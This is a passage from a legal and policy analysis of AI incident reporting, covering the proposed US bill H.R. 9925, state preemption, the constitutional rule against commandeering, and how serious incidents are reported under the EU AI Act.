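| Second recipient | Federal government, if state officials choose | State attorneys general who opt in |
| Theft of weights without injury | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control without injury | Not reportable | Probably reportable, even during a test |
| Usual deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
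| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million for each day |
| Who can face that penalty | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |

Because the penalty is daily, a report ten days late could cost a company $10 million. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed outside organisation would carry it out, with access to the company's records and staff. This would let the central authority check what at least the biggest developers had told it.

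Section 8 of the bill may discourage companies from reporting, because it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that reports a loss of control to the Under Secretary is telling the department that could suspend its model, so the company may be slow to decide that it has a "reasonable belief".

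### How states would get their copies

Reports now go from the states to Washington, and H.R. 9925 would reverse that direction. The Under Secretary would receive every report, and section 4(i) would let state attorneys general opt in to receive them too. They could also opt in to receive companies' regular summaries of risk from internal use of their models. California officials have no express power to forward those summaries today.

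A state attorney general who opts in can also sue a developer for penalties or an injunction. The state must notify the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary beforehand, if feasible. The federal government can then join the case, and if it brings its own action over the same violations, the state's case must wait.

Copies would go to attorneys general, who are prosecutors and litigators, while California's reports now go to an emergency office. The bill has no rule on whether an attorney general may share a report with such an office. It exempts outside assessors' reports, but not incident reports, from the federal Freedom of Information Act, and it leaves open how state records laws would treat the copies. An Under Secretary worried about leaks would have much the same reason to withhold reports as California officials have now. In the condition $B + qF > C$, the Under Secretary takes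 the place of the lower-tier regulator, and $F$ is again zero because the bill sets no penalty for failing to share.

A second analyst is most useful when they see every report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a federal analyst and a state analyst each independently miss the importance of one report in five. If both read every report, only 4% go unnoticed. If the state analyst sees a random half, 12% do. If the state analyst sees only the reports the federal analyst considers important enough to forward, 20% still go unnoticed, because the state never receives the ones the federal analyst misjudged. A working opt-in would give the state all of the reports.

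### Could the Under Secretary shut the states out?

Attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to the regulations promulgated by the Under Secretary under section 3". But section 3(e) provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write regulations on how the opt-in works and how to send reports securely to the states. For three other sets of rules, the bill uses "shall" and sets a 180-day deadline. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists those three deadlines but none for the opt-in.

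An Under Secretary who wanted to keep the reports could therefore decline to write regulations and argue that states had nothing to opt in under. Courts often treat a contrast between "may" and "shall" in one statute as deliberate, as the Supreme Court did in *Lopez v. Davis* (2001). A state would also find it hard to force the Under Secretary to write the rules. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court held that judges can compel a federal agency to act only when the law requires a specific action.

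States could reasonably reply that "may" lets the Under Secretary choose the procedure for opting in, and that an attorney general can opt in by letter if no procedure exists. Section 4(i) lets attorneys general opt in, and section 4(j) lets them sue once they have. Courts try not to read statutes in ways that make provisions useless, and both of these would be useless if the Under Secretary could block them by doing nothing.

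It isn't clear which argument would win. Even if the states won, they might wait a year or more for a ruling and receive nothing in the meantime. They also couldn't bring their own cases under the Act, because that right depends on the opt-in. The Under Secretary could achieve much the same result with regulations that few states could meet, such as a requirement to build secure reading rooms. The bill's instruction to limit access to people with "a specific need to know" would help justify such rules.

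Congress could fix most of the problem by changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline. It could also let states opt in by letter until the rules exist, and require the Under Secretary to send each report within a day or two. Parallel reporting would be even more reliable, because the state's copy wouldn't pass through the Under Secretary. The June draft apparently took this approach. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it required companies to report incidents to both federal and state regulators within 15 days. If so, the July bill shortened the deadline and gave the central authority more control over who else sees the report.

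### The dispute over preemption

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors mean this to displace the three state laws, but California could argue that duties already in force are not "new".

A single national channel has advantages for reporting. In the first hours after an incident, the people who understand it best are also trying to stop it, and every extra form takes some of their time. With one definition and one recipient, federal analysts can count each event once without matching files from Illinois and New York. Federal authorities would also learn more from the bill's wider definition than they would if states forwarded every report they receive under their present laws.

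The tech industry makes a broader case for uniform rules. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that preemption was not an objective in itself and that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses the most. The concern about small businesses barely applies to state frontier laws, which cover only the few companies that train frontier models.

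CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Eliminating some duplicate incident reports for a few frontier developers could account for very little of the total.

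At the same debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Courts could then apply the ordinary rule that a state law gives way where it directly conflicts with a federal one. State officials would still receive reports directly, alongside federal officials. Direct reporting to states matters most when federal officials have a political reason to ignore an incident, because under H.R. 9925 the states would depend on those same officials for copies of the reports.

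States would also lose the ability to try other designs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill this year that would have required safety incidents at large developers to be reported to a state AI office within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's profile of him, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back, but section 9 would bar its reporting rule.

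However, Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and H.R. 9925 mainly addresses those risks. At the debate he criticised a three-year bar on state laws, a limit from the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The preemption in H.R. 9925 has no end date, so his worry about rules that can't keep up applies to it even more.

The bill gives him some grounds for that worry. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but may not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the federal reporting rule. States couldn't adopt their own reporting rules for those developers, because section 9 covers incidents "involving an AI model" of any size. A developer that lost control of a model just under the threshold would not have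 to report it under H.R. 9925, and no state could require developers as such to do so. States could still impose duties on businesses that use AI, and general laws would still apply, including those that California's suit against OpenAI is based on.

States might also have to stop enforcing their reporting rules before the federal reporting channel opens, because Section 9 has no delayed start date and the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the channel. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the gap could last until 28 August. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

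The bill also neglects employees as a source of information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could report an incident through the channel meant for the public, but the bill does not protect employees from retaliation. The June draft included protections for AI employees.

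### Trahan's federal floor

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised bill that would, as a compromise, replace section 9 with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has also said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

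If the rest of the bill stayed the same, California's current reporting rule would probably fall below the floor, because it has a longer deadline and requires injury in cases where the federal bill doesn't. The wider and faster rule in Governor Newsom's plan would have a good chance of surviving. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was more protective. It could be hard to decide whether a law with a two-day deadline but a narrow definition of an incident was more protective. A court might compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the results could differ.

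A floor would make the opt-in less important, because states with stronger laws would receive reports straight from companies. But companies would have to file duplicate reports, and CCIA's members may feel they would still face the patchwork they wanted to escape. For incident reports, the burden seems small if the federal and state forms match. It would grow if each state defined incidents differently and companies had only two or three days to decide which definitions an event met.

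### The executive order and a voluntary bill

President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from a federal broadband programme. The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

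Butler argued after the signing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The task force can sue, but a judge must decide whether the state law is invalid. Winning could even harm a central authority, because if a court struck down California's reporting rule before a federal one existed, neither government would have a right to the reports. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state AI laws will take bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

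Another House bill, H.R. 9333, deals with voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems. People can report a flaw before it hurts anyone or causes an event that meets the legal definition of an incident, so voluntary reporting could add to the information collected through mandatory reporting. It is a poor substitute for incident reports because a company could still withhold its most embarrassing failures.

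### Where the bill stood in December 2026

As of 9 September, H.R. 9925 had not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the day the bill was introduced, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

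Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. She had not released its full text by the end of November.

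Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. In the next Congress, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto what they pass. At the debate on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules take effect on 1 January, so for most or all of 2027 companies will probably report to the states first.

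## What the US federal government can make states disclose

California may send its AI incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. H.R. 9925 would instead make developers report directly to a federal official. Congress could more simply leave the state's system in place and order Cal OES to forward every report, but it is unclear whether the Constitution allows such an order. The Supreme Court has barred Congress from making states run federal programmes, but it has never decided whether Congress may require them only to provide information.

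### The rule against commandeering

The federal government may not make states run federal programmes. Lawyers call this the rule against commandeering and usually trace it to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people any power that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

In *Printz v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) applied the rule to state and local officials. Until a national system was ready, the Brady Act, a gun control law, required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to find out within five business days whether a buyer could lawfully own a handgun. Two sheriffs challenged the requirement, and the Court ruled for them five to four. The majority held that Congress may not force state officers to carry out a federal programme, even if the work is light and the cause is good.

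One of the majority's reasons was accountability. If states do federal work at their own expense, members of Congress can take credit for a programme without raising taxes to pay for it, and local officials get the blame when it goes wrong. Forwarding a report costs a state almost nothing, but the state could still be blamed for a federal mistake. If a federal agency leaked a report that California had been forced to send, developers might blame California and tell it less afterwards.

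The Court left some room for a forwarding duty. The federal government had cited other laws that involve state officials, and the majority replied that those requiring only information "do not involve the precise issue before us here". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority, gave the example of a law that requires police to report missing children to the Justice Department. An order to forward AI incident reports would closely resemble that law, since Cal OES already has the reports and would only need to send copies.

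However, a footnote in the same opinion helps California. The dissenters argued that Congress could make hospital executives or school administrators share what they know about a gun buyer, so it should be able to make the police do the same. The majority answered that the Brady Act required information that "belongs to the State" and that officers could see only because of their jobs. The reports in Cal OES's files arguably fit this description. The majority also refused to weigh burdens against benefits, so federal lawyers could not rely on the argument that forwarding the reports is easy.

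Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, worried that in an emergency the country might need state officials before federal staff were available. His examples were the need for air raid wardens, mass inoculation against an epidemic and the threat of an international terrorist. The majority made no exception for emergencies, which could include an AI system spreading between companies' networks.

### Drivers' records and sports betting

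In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which limits how states may disclose personal information from their motor vehicle records. South Carolina argued that the law commandeered its officials. The Court disagreed because the act regulated states "as the owners of data bases" and did not require them to regulate their own citizens. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal government can regulate state driver information*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that compliance would take up state employees' time but did not think this made the law invalid.

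*Condon* is probably the best precedent for a forwarding duty, because Congress could claim to be regulating Cal OES as the owner of files. But the dispute in *Condon* was about stopping states from disclosing information. A forwarding duty would require them to disclose it to a federal agency, which might then use it to penalise a developer. That is closer to making states help enforce a federal law, and the Court stressed that the drivers' privacy act did not do this.

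In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The law's defenders argued that Congress may forbid a state to act even where it can't order it to. The Court called that distinction "empty". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018), six other justices joined the central holding of Justice Samuel Alito's opinion.

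*Murphy* also narrowed *Condon* to cases where Congress evenhandedly regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in. The privacy act covered companies that resell drivers' data as well as the states that collect it. An order addressed only to state AI offices would not meet this test. Congress would do better to write a law that covers everyone who holds a report of a critical safety incident, including the developer, its outside auditor and any state office. California could still cite the footnote in *Printz*, but its argument would be weaker because the developer would know the same facts.

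Simply ordering states to forward reports would therefore be legally risky. California could challenge the order in court, and its challenge would be more likely to succeed after *Murphy* than in 2000.

### Conflicting rulings on immigration data

The closest existing law is 8 U.S.C. 1373, which bars states and cities from restricting the sharing of information about a person's citizenship or immigration status with federal immigration authorities. Because it doesn't require officials to send anything, before *Murphy* it seemed constitutionally safer than a law requiring officials to share information.

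California relied on *Murphy* almost immediately, arguing in a 2018 filing in *United States of America v. State of California et al* that section 1373 was unconstitutional because it dictated what a state legislature could do and regulated no private party. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, every court to consider the question after *Murphy* found the section unconstitutional until the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in February 2020. The blogger had himself argued against the section and thought the Second Circuit's ruling "badly wrong".

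In the Second Circuit case, seven states and New York City challenged three conditions that the Justice Department had attached to the Byrne grant, which funds state and local law enforcement. According to Justia's *New York v. United States Department of Justice* (2020), applicants had to certify that they complied with federal law on sharing immigration information, tell federal authorities on request when they would release jailed immigrants who were in the country unlawfully, and let immigration officers see those immigrants in jail. The court upheld all three. LexisNexis' *CA2 on Byrne Grants* (2020) quotes the court's conclusion that the certification did not breach the rule against commandeering.

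Three other appeals courts had already ruled against the administration on such conditions, according to Documented's New York news digest *Early Arrival* (2020). They did so largely because Congress had not authorized the attorney general to impose the conditions, so they did not all disagree with the Second Circuit about commandeering. The Supreme Court never settled the conflict because the parties dropped the cases in 2021, after President Biden took office.

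The second Trump administration has gone back to court, suing Illinois and Chicago. In *United States v. Illinois* (2025), a federal judge dismissed that suit, holding that the Tenth Amendment protected the decision not to help enforce civil immigration law. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, cites the suit in *Is Federal Anti-Sanctuary Law Constitutional?* and argues that without cooperation, local authorities release people who are disproportionately likely to commit further crimes. The Second Circuit also has an appeal over New York's limits on sharing drivers' records. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia back New Jersey and other states' *United States of America v. State of New York* (2026), a brief filed in August.

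Even if the courts upheld section 1373, a similar law for AI would achieve little. It might invalidate a state rule requiring officials to withhold incident reports from the federal government, but an official at Cal OES could still decline, without penalty, to send a report.

### Deaths in custody and the 10% penalty

Congress can also attach a reporting condition to federal money. O'Connor pointed to this option in *Printz*, with highway safety grants as her example. But in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state such conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress may not threaten to withdraw so much money that states have no real choice.

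The Death in Custody Reporting Act shows how such a condition can fail. States must report every death during arrest, transport or incarceration to the Justice Department, with its time, place and circumstances. *Data on Deaths in Custody Limited Despite Laws for Transparency*, from NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies, reports that a noncompliant state can lose up to 10% of its federal Byrne grant. The Second Circuit case concerned the same grant.

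The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared states' records of deaths in custody for the 2021 fiscal year with public sources. GAO's *Deaths in Custody* (2022) found nearly 1,000 deaths (990, according to TIME) that states potentially should have reported but had not. At least 649 of them were arrest-related deaths listed in a non-profit's public database, according to NCJA's *DOJ Undercounted Almost 1 000 Prison, Arrest Deaths, Probe Finds*. GAO also found that 70% of the records states did send lacked at least one required element. Only two of the 47 states that sent records filled in every required field in all of them, according to the auditors, as quoted in Above the Law's *1,000 Deaths In Custody Went Unreported Last Year*.

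The department told a congressional investigation, which the NCJA cites, that it had response rates near 100% before Congress rewrote the law in 2013. Its statisticians had collected the figures directly from prisons and local jails. Under the new system, an agency in each state gathers the reports and sends them to the department's grants office. The department therefore missed more deaths once reports went through a state agency, even though states faced a possible penalty under the law.

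This comparison supports direct reporting, but the extra tier may not explain the whole decline. Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes that the grants office's job is to award money, not to compile statistics. It also cites an investigation by the radio station WBUR, which found 37 deaths local sheriffs had never reported to the department, so some of the failure began below the state agency.

There is little sign that the penalty had any effect. According to NPR (2023), the department had not worked out by August 2022 whether states were complying, so it had no basis then for deciding whose grant to cut. It is unclear whether it has ever cut one. In the condition $B + qF > C$, the law set a value for $F$ but left $q$ close to zero. Suppose a state receives a $10 million grant and thinks there is a 2% chance of losing a tenth of it. The expected loss is $20,000, which is less than it would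 cost to employ someone to chase missing reports from every sheriff.

States also got little in return for reporting, so $B$ was low too. State officials have less reason to correct their figures if they never see them used. The department told the auditors that it hadn't studied the state data, partly because they were incomplete. GAO said in a slide presentation that collection began in 2020, four years late, and that in September 2022 officials had no plans to publish the figures. A report to Congress was due in 2016, but the department expected to finish it in 2024.

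A grant condition for AI incidents would need better enforcement, and unreported incidents would be harder to find than unreported deaths. GAO could compare the states' records with public lists of deaths, but a model that escapes its controls inside a company may leave no public trace. The federal agency would need the right to audit the state's files, and the state would have to agree to audits as part of the grant.

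Congress could also make federal standards a condition of continued state regulation. The *Printz* majority described earlier cases in which the Court had allowed this in a field that Congress could have taken over completely. For example, Congress could let California keep its own incident-reporting law only if Cal OES forwards each report within a day. If California refused, its reporting law would lapse. This threat would matter more to the state than losing a small grant, and it would fit easily into a bill like Trahan's that leaves stronger state laws standing. The federal government would still need its own reporting rule in case a state refused.

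### Food-aid records

Several states have recently refused federal demands for data even with money at stake. The Department of Agriculture wanted detailed records, including immigration status, on people who had applied for or received benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 42 million people buy groceries. The department argued it needed the records to find fraud and waste. The states that sued feared it would pass them to immigration enforcement, which they believed would be illegal.

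The Associated Press's *A judge says she'll rule that the US still cannot force states* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the department's demand for SNAP recipients' data in 2025 after 22 states sued. In December the department offered new protocols for protecting the data and threatened to stop paying the states' administrative costs if they still refused. Chesney also blocked that threat in late February 2026. According to TAG24's *Trump administration's bid to force states to supply SNAP recipients' data blocked*, she found the demands unlawful and the existing data protections insufficient. Her order is preliminary and does not end the lawsuit.

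Most states gave the department what it asked for. Of the states that sued, only Nevada complied, and it was the only one without a Democratic governor. The gaps in the department's national dataset therefore followed party lines. AI incident data could have a larger gap of the same kind. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors, so if all three stopped forwarding reports during a dispute with a Republican president, the federal government would receive no incident reports from any state with a frontier AI law.

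Courts have also been wary of conditions that have little to do with the programme being funded. In a separate case, 20 states challenged requirements on immigration, "gender ideology" and women's sports that the Agriculture Department had attached to food programmes. CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration effort to add new restrictions, conditions to SNAP* reports that Judge Myong Joun blocked the requirements in June 2026. *20 States Win Right to Pursue Lawsuit Over Trump SNAP Benefit Rules* (Higham, 2026) reports that on 16 November he refused to dismiss the suit. A president who wanted AI incident reports would have a stronger legal case if Congress had written that condition into a grant for AI safety or cybersecurity.

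### Voter rolls

In summer 2025 the Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter registration list. The full lists contain birth dates, driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers. The department has since sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing to hand over the full lists.

ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) describes two legal theories behind the Justice Department's voter data suits. The department first relied on election laws that require states to keep accurate lists, but judges found that those laws gave it only limited enforcement powers. It then turned to Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which Congress passed because officials in the South were destroying or hiding records that would have shown discrimination against Black voters. Title III lets the attorney general demand voting records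 that "come into" the possession of election officials.

The second theory failed partly because of those two words. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that Michigan's officials had created the state's list themselves and so had not received it from anyone. On that reasoning, a voter's application form comes into the state's possession, but the list that the state compiles from those forms does not. Law & Crime's *Appeals court says DOJ wants to seize voter rolls* reports that the judges compared this to a baker buying flour and eggs and then making a cake. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware federal judge dismisses DOJ case asking for electronic voter info* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Andrews used the same reasoning when he dismissed the Delaware suit on 10 November.

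An AI incident report would differ from those lists because a developer writes it and the state receives it. If Congress used similar wording to give a federal agency access to AI records, the agency could ask for the original reports but perhaps not for the state's own database or analysis of them. A law that named each kind of record would be safer. These rulings interpret statutes, so they don't settle whether Congress could constitutionally demand the lists under a clearer law.

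The department has lost consistently. By 16 October, judges had issued final rulings in 26 of the cases, and Republican presidents had appointed 12 of those judges. One state had settled. After the Delaware decision, a lawyer on the winning side told WHYY (*Judge rejects feds’ attempt to obtain Delaware’s private voting data*) that all 28 district courts with active cases had rejected the department's claims.

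A federal judge in Washington, D.C. went further in October and struck down the Justice Department's policy of collecting state voter lists. Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*, reports that the ruling also stops the department from using lists that states gave it voluntarily under the policy. Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, whose founder's law firm has opposed the department in these disputes. On 2 November the judge refused to suspend her order during the department's appeal, according to Berg (2026), in *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election*.

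### When withholding protects people

The voter-roll dispute suggests that a state can be right to withhold information. The Justice Department planned to compare the voter lists with a Department of Homeland Security system that checks citizenship. Sneed (2026) reports in *Appeals court deals biggest setback yet to Trump DOJ’s demands* that this system has a reputation for wrongly flagging eligible voters, especially naturalised citizens, because some of its records are out of date.

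In one example of what could follow, the Justice Department drew up a list of 20,000 "likely" noncitizens on California's voter roll before the November election and asked courts to make officials set their ballots aside. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles found that 42% of the names were not on the current roll and that the list included naturalised citizens. Two appeals judges, one of them a Trump appointee, saw a material risk that the request would take away people's votes. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 2 November and gave no reasons, according to KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026).

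Federal officials reply that nobody can check a state's records without seeing them. The Justice Department told the states that it needed their voter lists to see whether they were following federal election law, and a state with careless records has its own reasons to resist such a check. In the food-aid dispute, the administration says that data from the states that complied showed more fraud than it had expected, but it has not released the details, so outsiders can't judge the claim. Federal officials could also argue that some errors in the California list came from working without an up-to-date roll. That might explain why the list included people who were no longer registered, but not why it included naturalised citizens, since a voter roll would not correct an outdated immigration record.

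The states' argument is the stronger one on voter rolls, where the data were personal, the federal matching was unreliable and a mistake could have kept someone from voting. AI incident reports carry less of that risk, because California requires only a few basic facts and most reports will concern a company's systems, not private individuals. But a fuller report might include a user's conversations, an injured person's medical details or the name of an employee who raised the alarm. A government could also use confidential reports selectively against a developer it disliked.

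States and Congress can reduce most of these dangers without keeping the whole report from Washington. Michigan gave the Justice Department the public version of its voter list and withheld the rest. California could likewise remove names and conversations from an incident report and send the technical account of what went wrong. Congress could also forbid the receiving agency to use reports for unrelated purposes. A promise from the agency alone would not reassure many states, because at the hearing in Delaware the Justice Department still reserved the right to share voters' data with Homeland Security.

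The states in these disputes also refused openly, which let judges examine their reasons. If Cal OES keeps an AI report without telling federal officials, they can't challenge the decision. A state that wants to withhold a report could at least tell the federal agency that the report exists, when it arrived and why the state is withholding it. The agency could then negotiate for a redacted copy or go to court.

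### Asking the developer instead

Congress can avoid most of these constitutional problems by requiring companies to report the information themselves. The majority in *Printz* repeated an earlier conclusion that the Constitution gives Congress "the power to regulate individuals, not States". A federal law requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to report a loss of control within 72 hours would not require Cal OES to do anything, just as federal tax filing rules don't require state tax offices to act. Congress also wouldn't need to offer a grant or persuade a governor.

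*Murphy* also applies to the part of H.R. 9925 that would displace state reporting laws. According to SCOTUSblog, the decision means that valid preemption must rest on a federal law that regulates private actors. The bill would regulate developers by replacing their state reporting duties with a federal one. A law that only froze state AI laws would be easier to challenge as a command to state legislatures, although its defenders could argue that it gives developers a right to operate free of state rules.

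A duty on developers can also cover documents that California officials have no express power to forward, such as the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of models, because the developer wrote them and still has them. It does not cover what a state finds out for itself, including a whistleblower's account or the evidence California's attorney general gathers in his suit against OpenAI. To get that information, a federal agency would still have to ask the state, offer it something in return or seek particular records through a court.

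## The EU AI Act: incident reports through national authorities

The EU has no equivalent of the American rule against commandeering. National authorities carry out much of EU law, and an EU regulation can order them to send information to the European Commission. The AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires national authorities to "immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident", even if they have taken no action on it.

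This is the forwarding duty that California's law lacks. As of December 2026, there are probably no reports to forward, because the EU has postponed the rules that decide which AI systems the duty covers. Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty, already in force, to report directly to the Commission. OpenAI has told the Commission about both the Hugging Face hack and the hijacked German website.

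### Two channels to the Commission

The Act treats an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring system could therefore count as a serious incident, though none of the three US state laws would cover it.

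Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, policing and emergency services and those that keep products such as lifts safe. The company that develops the system or sells it under its own name (the provider) must report a serious incident to the national body that checks products on sale (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident occurred. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", a breach of the law that harms people in several countries.

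The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This requirement partly addresses LaRoche's complaint that the US state laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, which under EU product law can include a recall.

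Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches that threshold. Under Article 55(1)(c), the developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. It must also tell national authorities "as appropriate", so the central authority gets every report, including some that national authorities do not.

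The deadlines of two and 15 days that Fortune (2026) attributes to Article 55 come from a voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines, which match those in Article 73 except that the code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. Developers must then update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

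In the earlier example of a theft discovered on 1 March 2027, a developer that had signed the code would probably have to report by 6 March even if nobody had been hurt, unlike under the US state laws. But Meta refused to sign in 2025, and developers that haven't signed have only the vaguer wording of Article 55 to follow.

### A death in Portugal

Suppose a Dutch company launches software in 2028 that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A dispatch centre in Portugal uses it, the software gives a call about a stroke low priority, and the patient dies. The company learns of the death on 1 March. Such software is high-risk, so the company must report the death to the Portuguese authority by 11 March. If the report arrives that day, the authority has until 18 March to act, but it must notify the Commission immediately.

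The company might never file a report if the dispatch centre blames a tired operator and doesn't suspect the software. The company might also conclude that its software played no part, and it has to report only if it at least suspects a causal link. If the centre does identify a serious incident, Article 26 of the Act requires it to inform the company and then the authority, which gives the authority a second source if the company keeps quiet.

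After the Portuguese authority receives the report, the Commission depends on that authority to notify it. Even if it is notified, the Commission could fail to connect the case with a similar death in Poland.

The software might run on a general-purpose model from an American developer. If the model caused the error, that developer must also report to the AI Office. But it may not know about the death, because Article 73 doesn't require the Dutch company to send it a copy of the report. If both companies report, the Commission will receive two accounts of the same death through different channels, and someone will have to match them.

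The route changes again if the American developer built both the model and the emergency software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority.

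That authority is the one in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the American developer's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority about the death in Portugal. The new rule doesn't require the Office to tell the Portuguese authority, although Portuguese officials are best placed to visit the dispatch centre.

| | Dutch company, using another firm's model | American company that built both model and software | American developer of the model alone |
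|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 73 | Article 75(1a), added by the Omnibus | Article 55(1)(c) |
| First recipient | Portuguese authority | AI Office | AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" |
| Deadline after a death | 10 days | 10 days | "Without undue delay", or 10 days under the code |
| Next step | Portugal must notify the Commission immediately | AI Office must promptly inform Ireland | Article 55 sets none |
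| Who may not hear | The Commission, if Portugal sends nothing | Portugal | Portugal |
| In operation in December 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

Under the Omnibus, national authorities still oversee several kinds of AI system, including those used in critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices, even when one company builds both the model and the system. If an AI failure shut down a power grid, the report would therefore still go to a national authority first, even though such incidents have the shortest reporting deadline and may well affect neighbouring countries.

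### Incidents that other rules take out of the AI channel

If the emergency software counted as a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act would require the manufacturer to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as the software systematically giving lower priority to callers with foreign accents. The manufacturer would report the death under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own deadlines and database.

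The same limit applies to providers in other fields that already have an equivalent duty to report incidents under EU law. Banks, for example, must report serious technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A bank might therefore tell its financial supervisor about a costly failure in its credit-scoring system and tell the AI authority only if the system discriminated unlawfully. It isn't always clear which duties are "equivalent", because a rule about network outages may not require companies to report whether AI was the cause.

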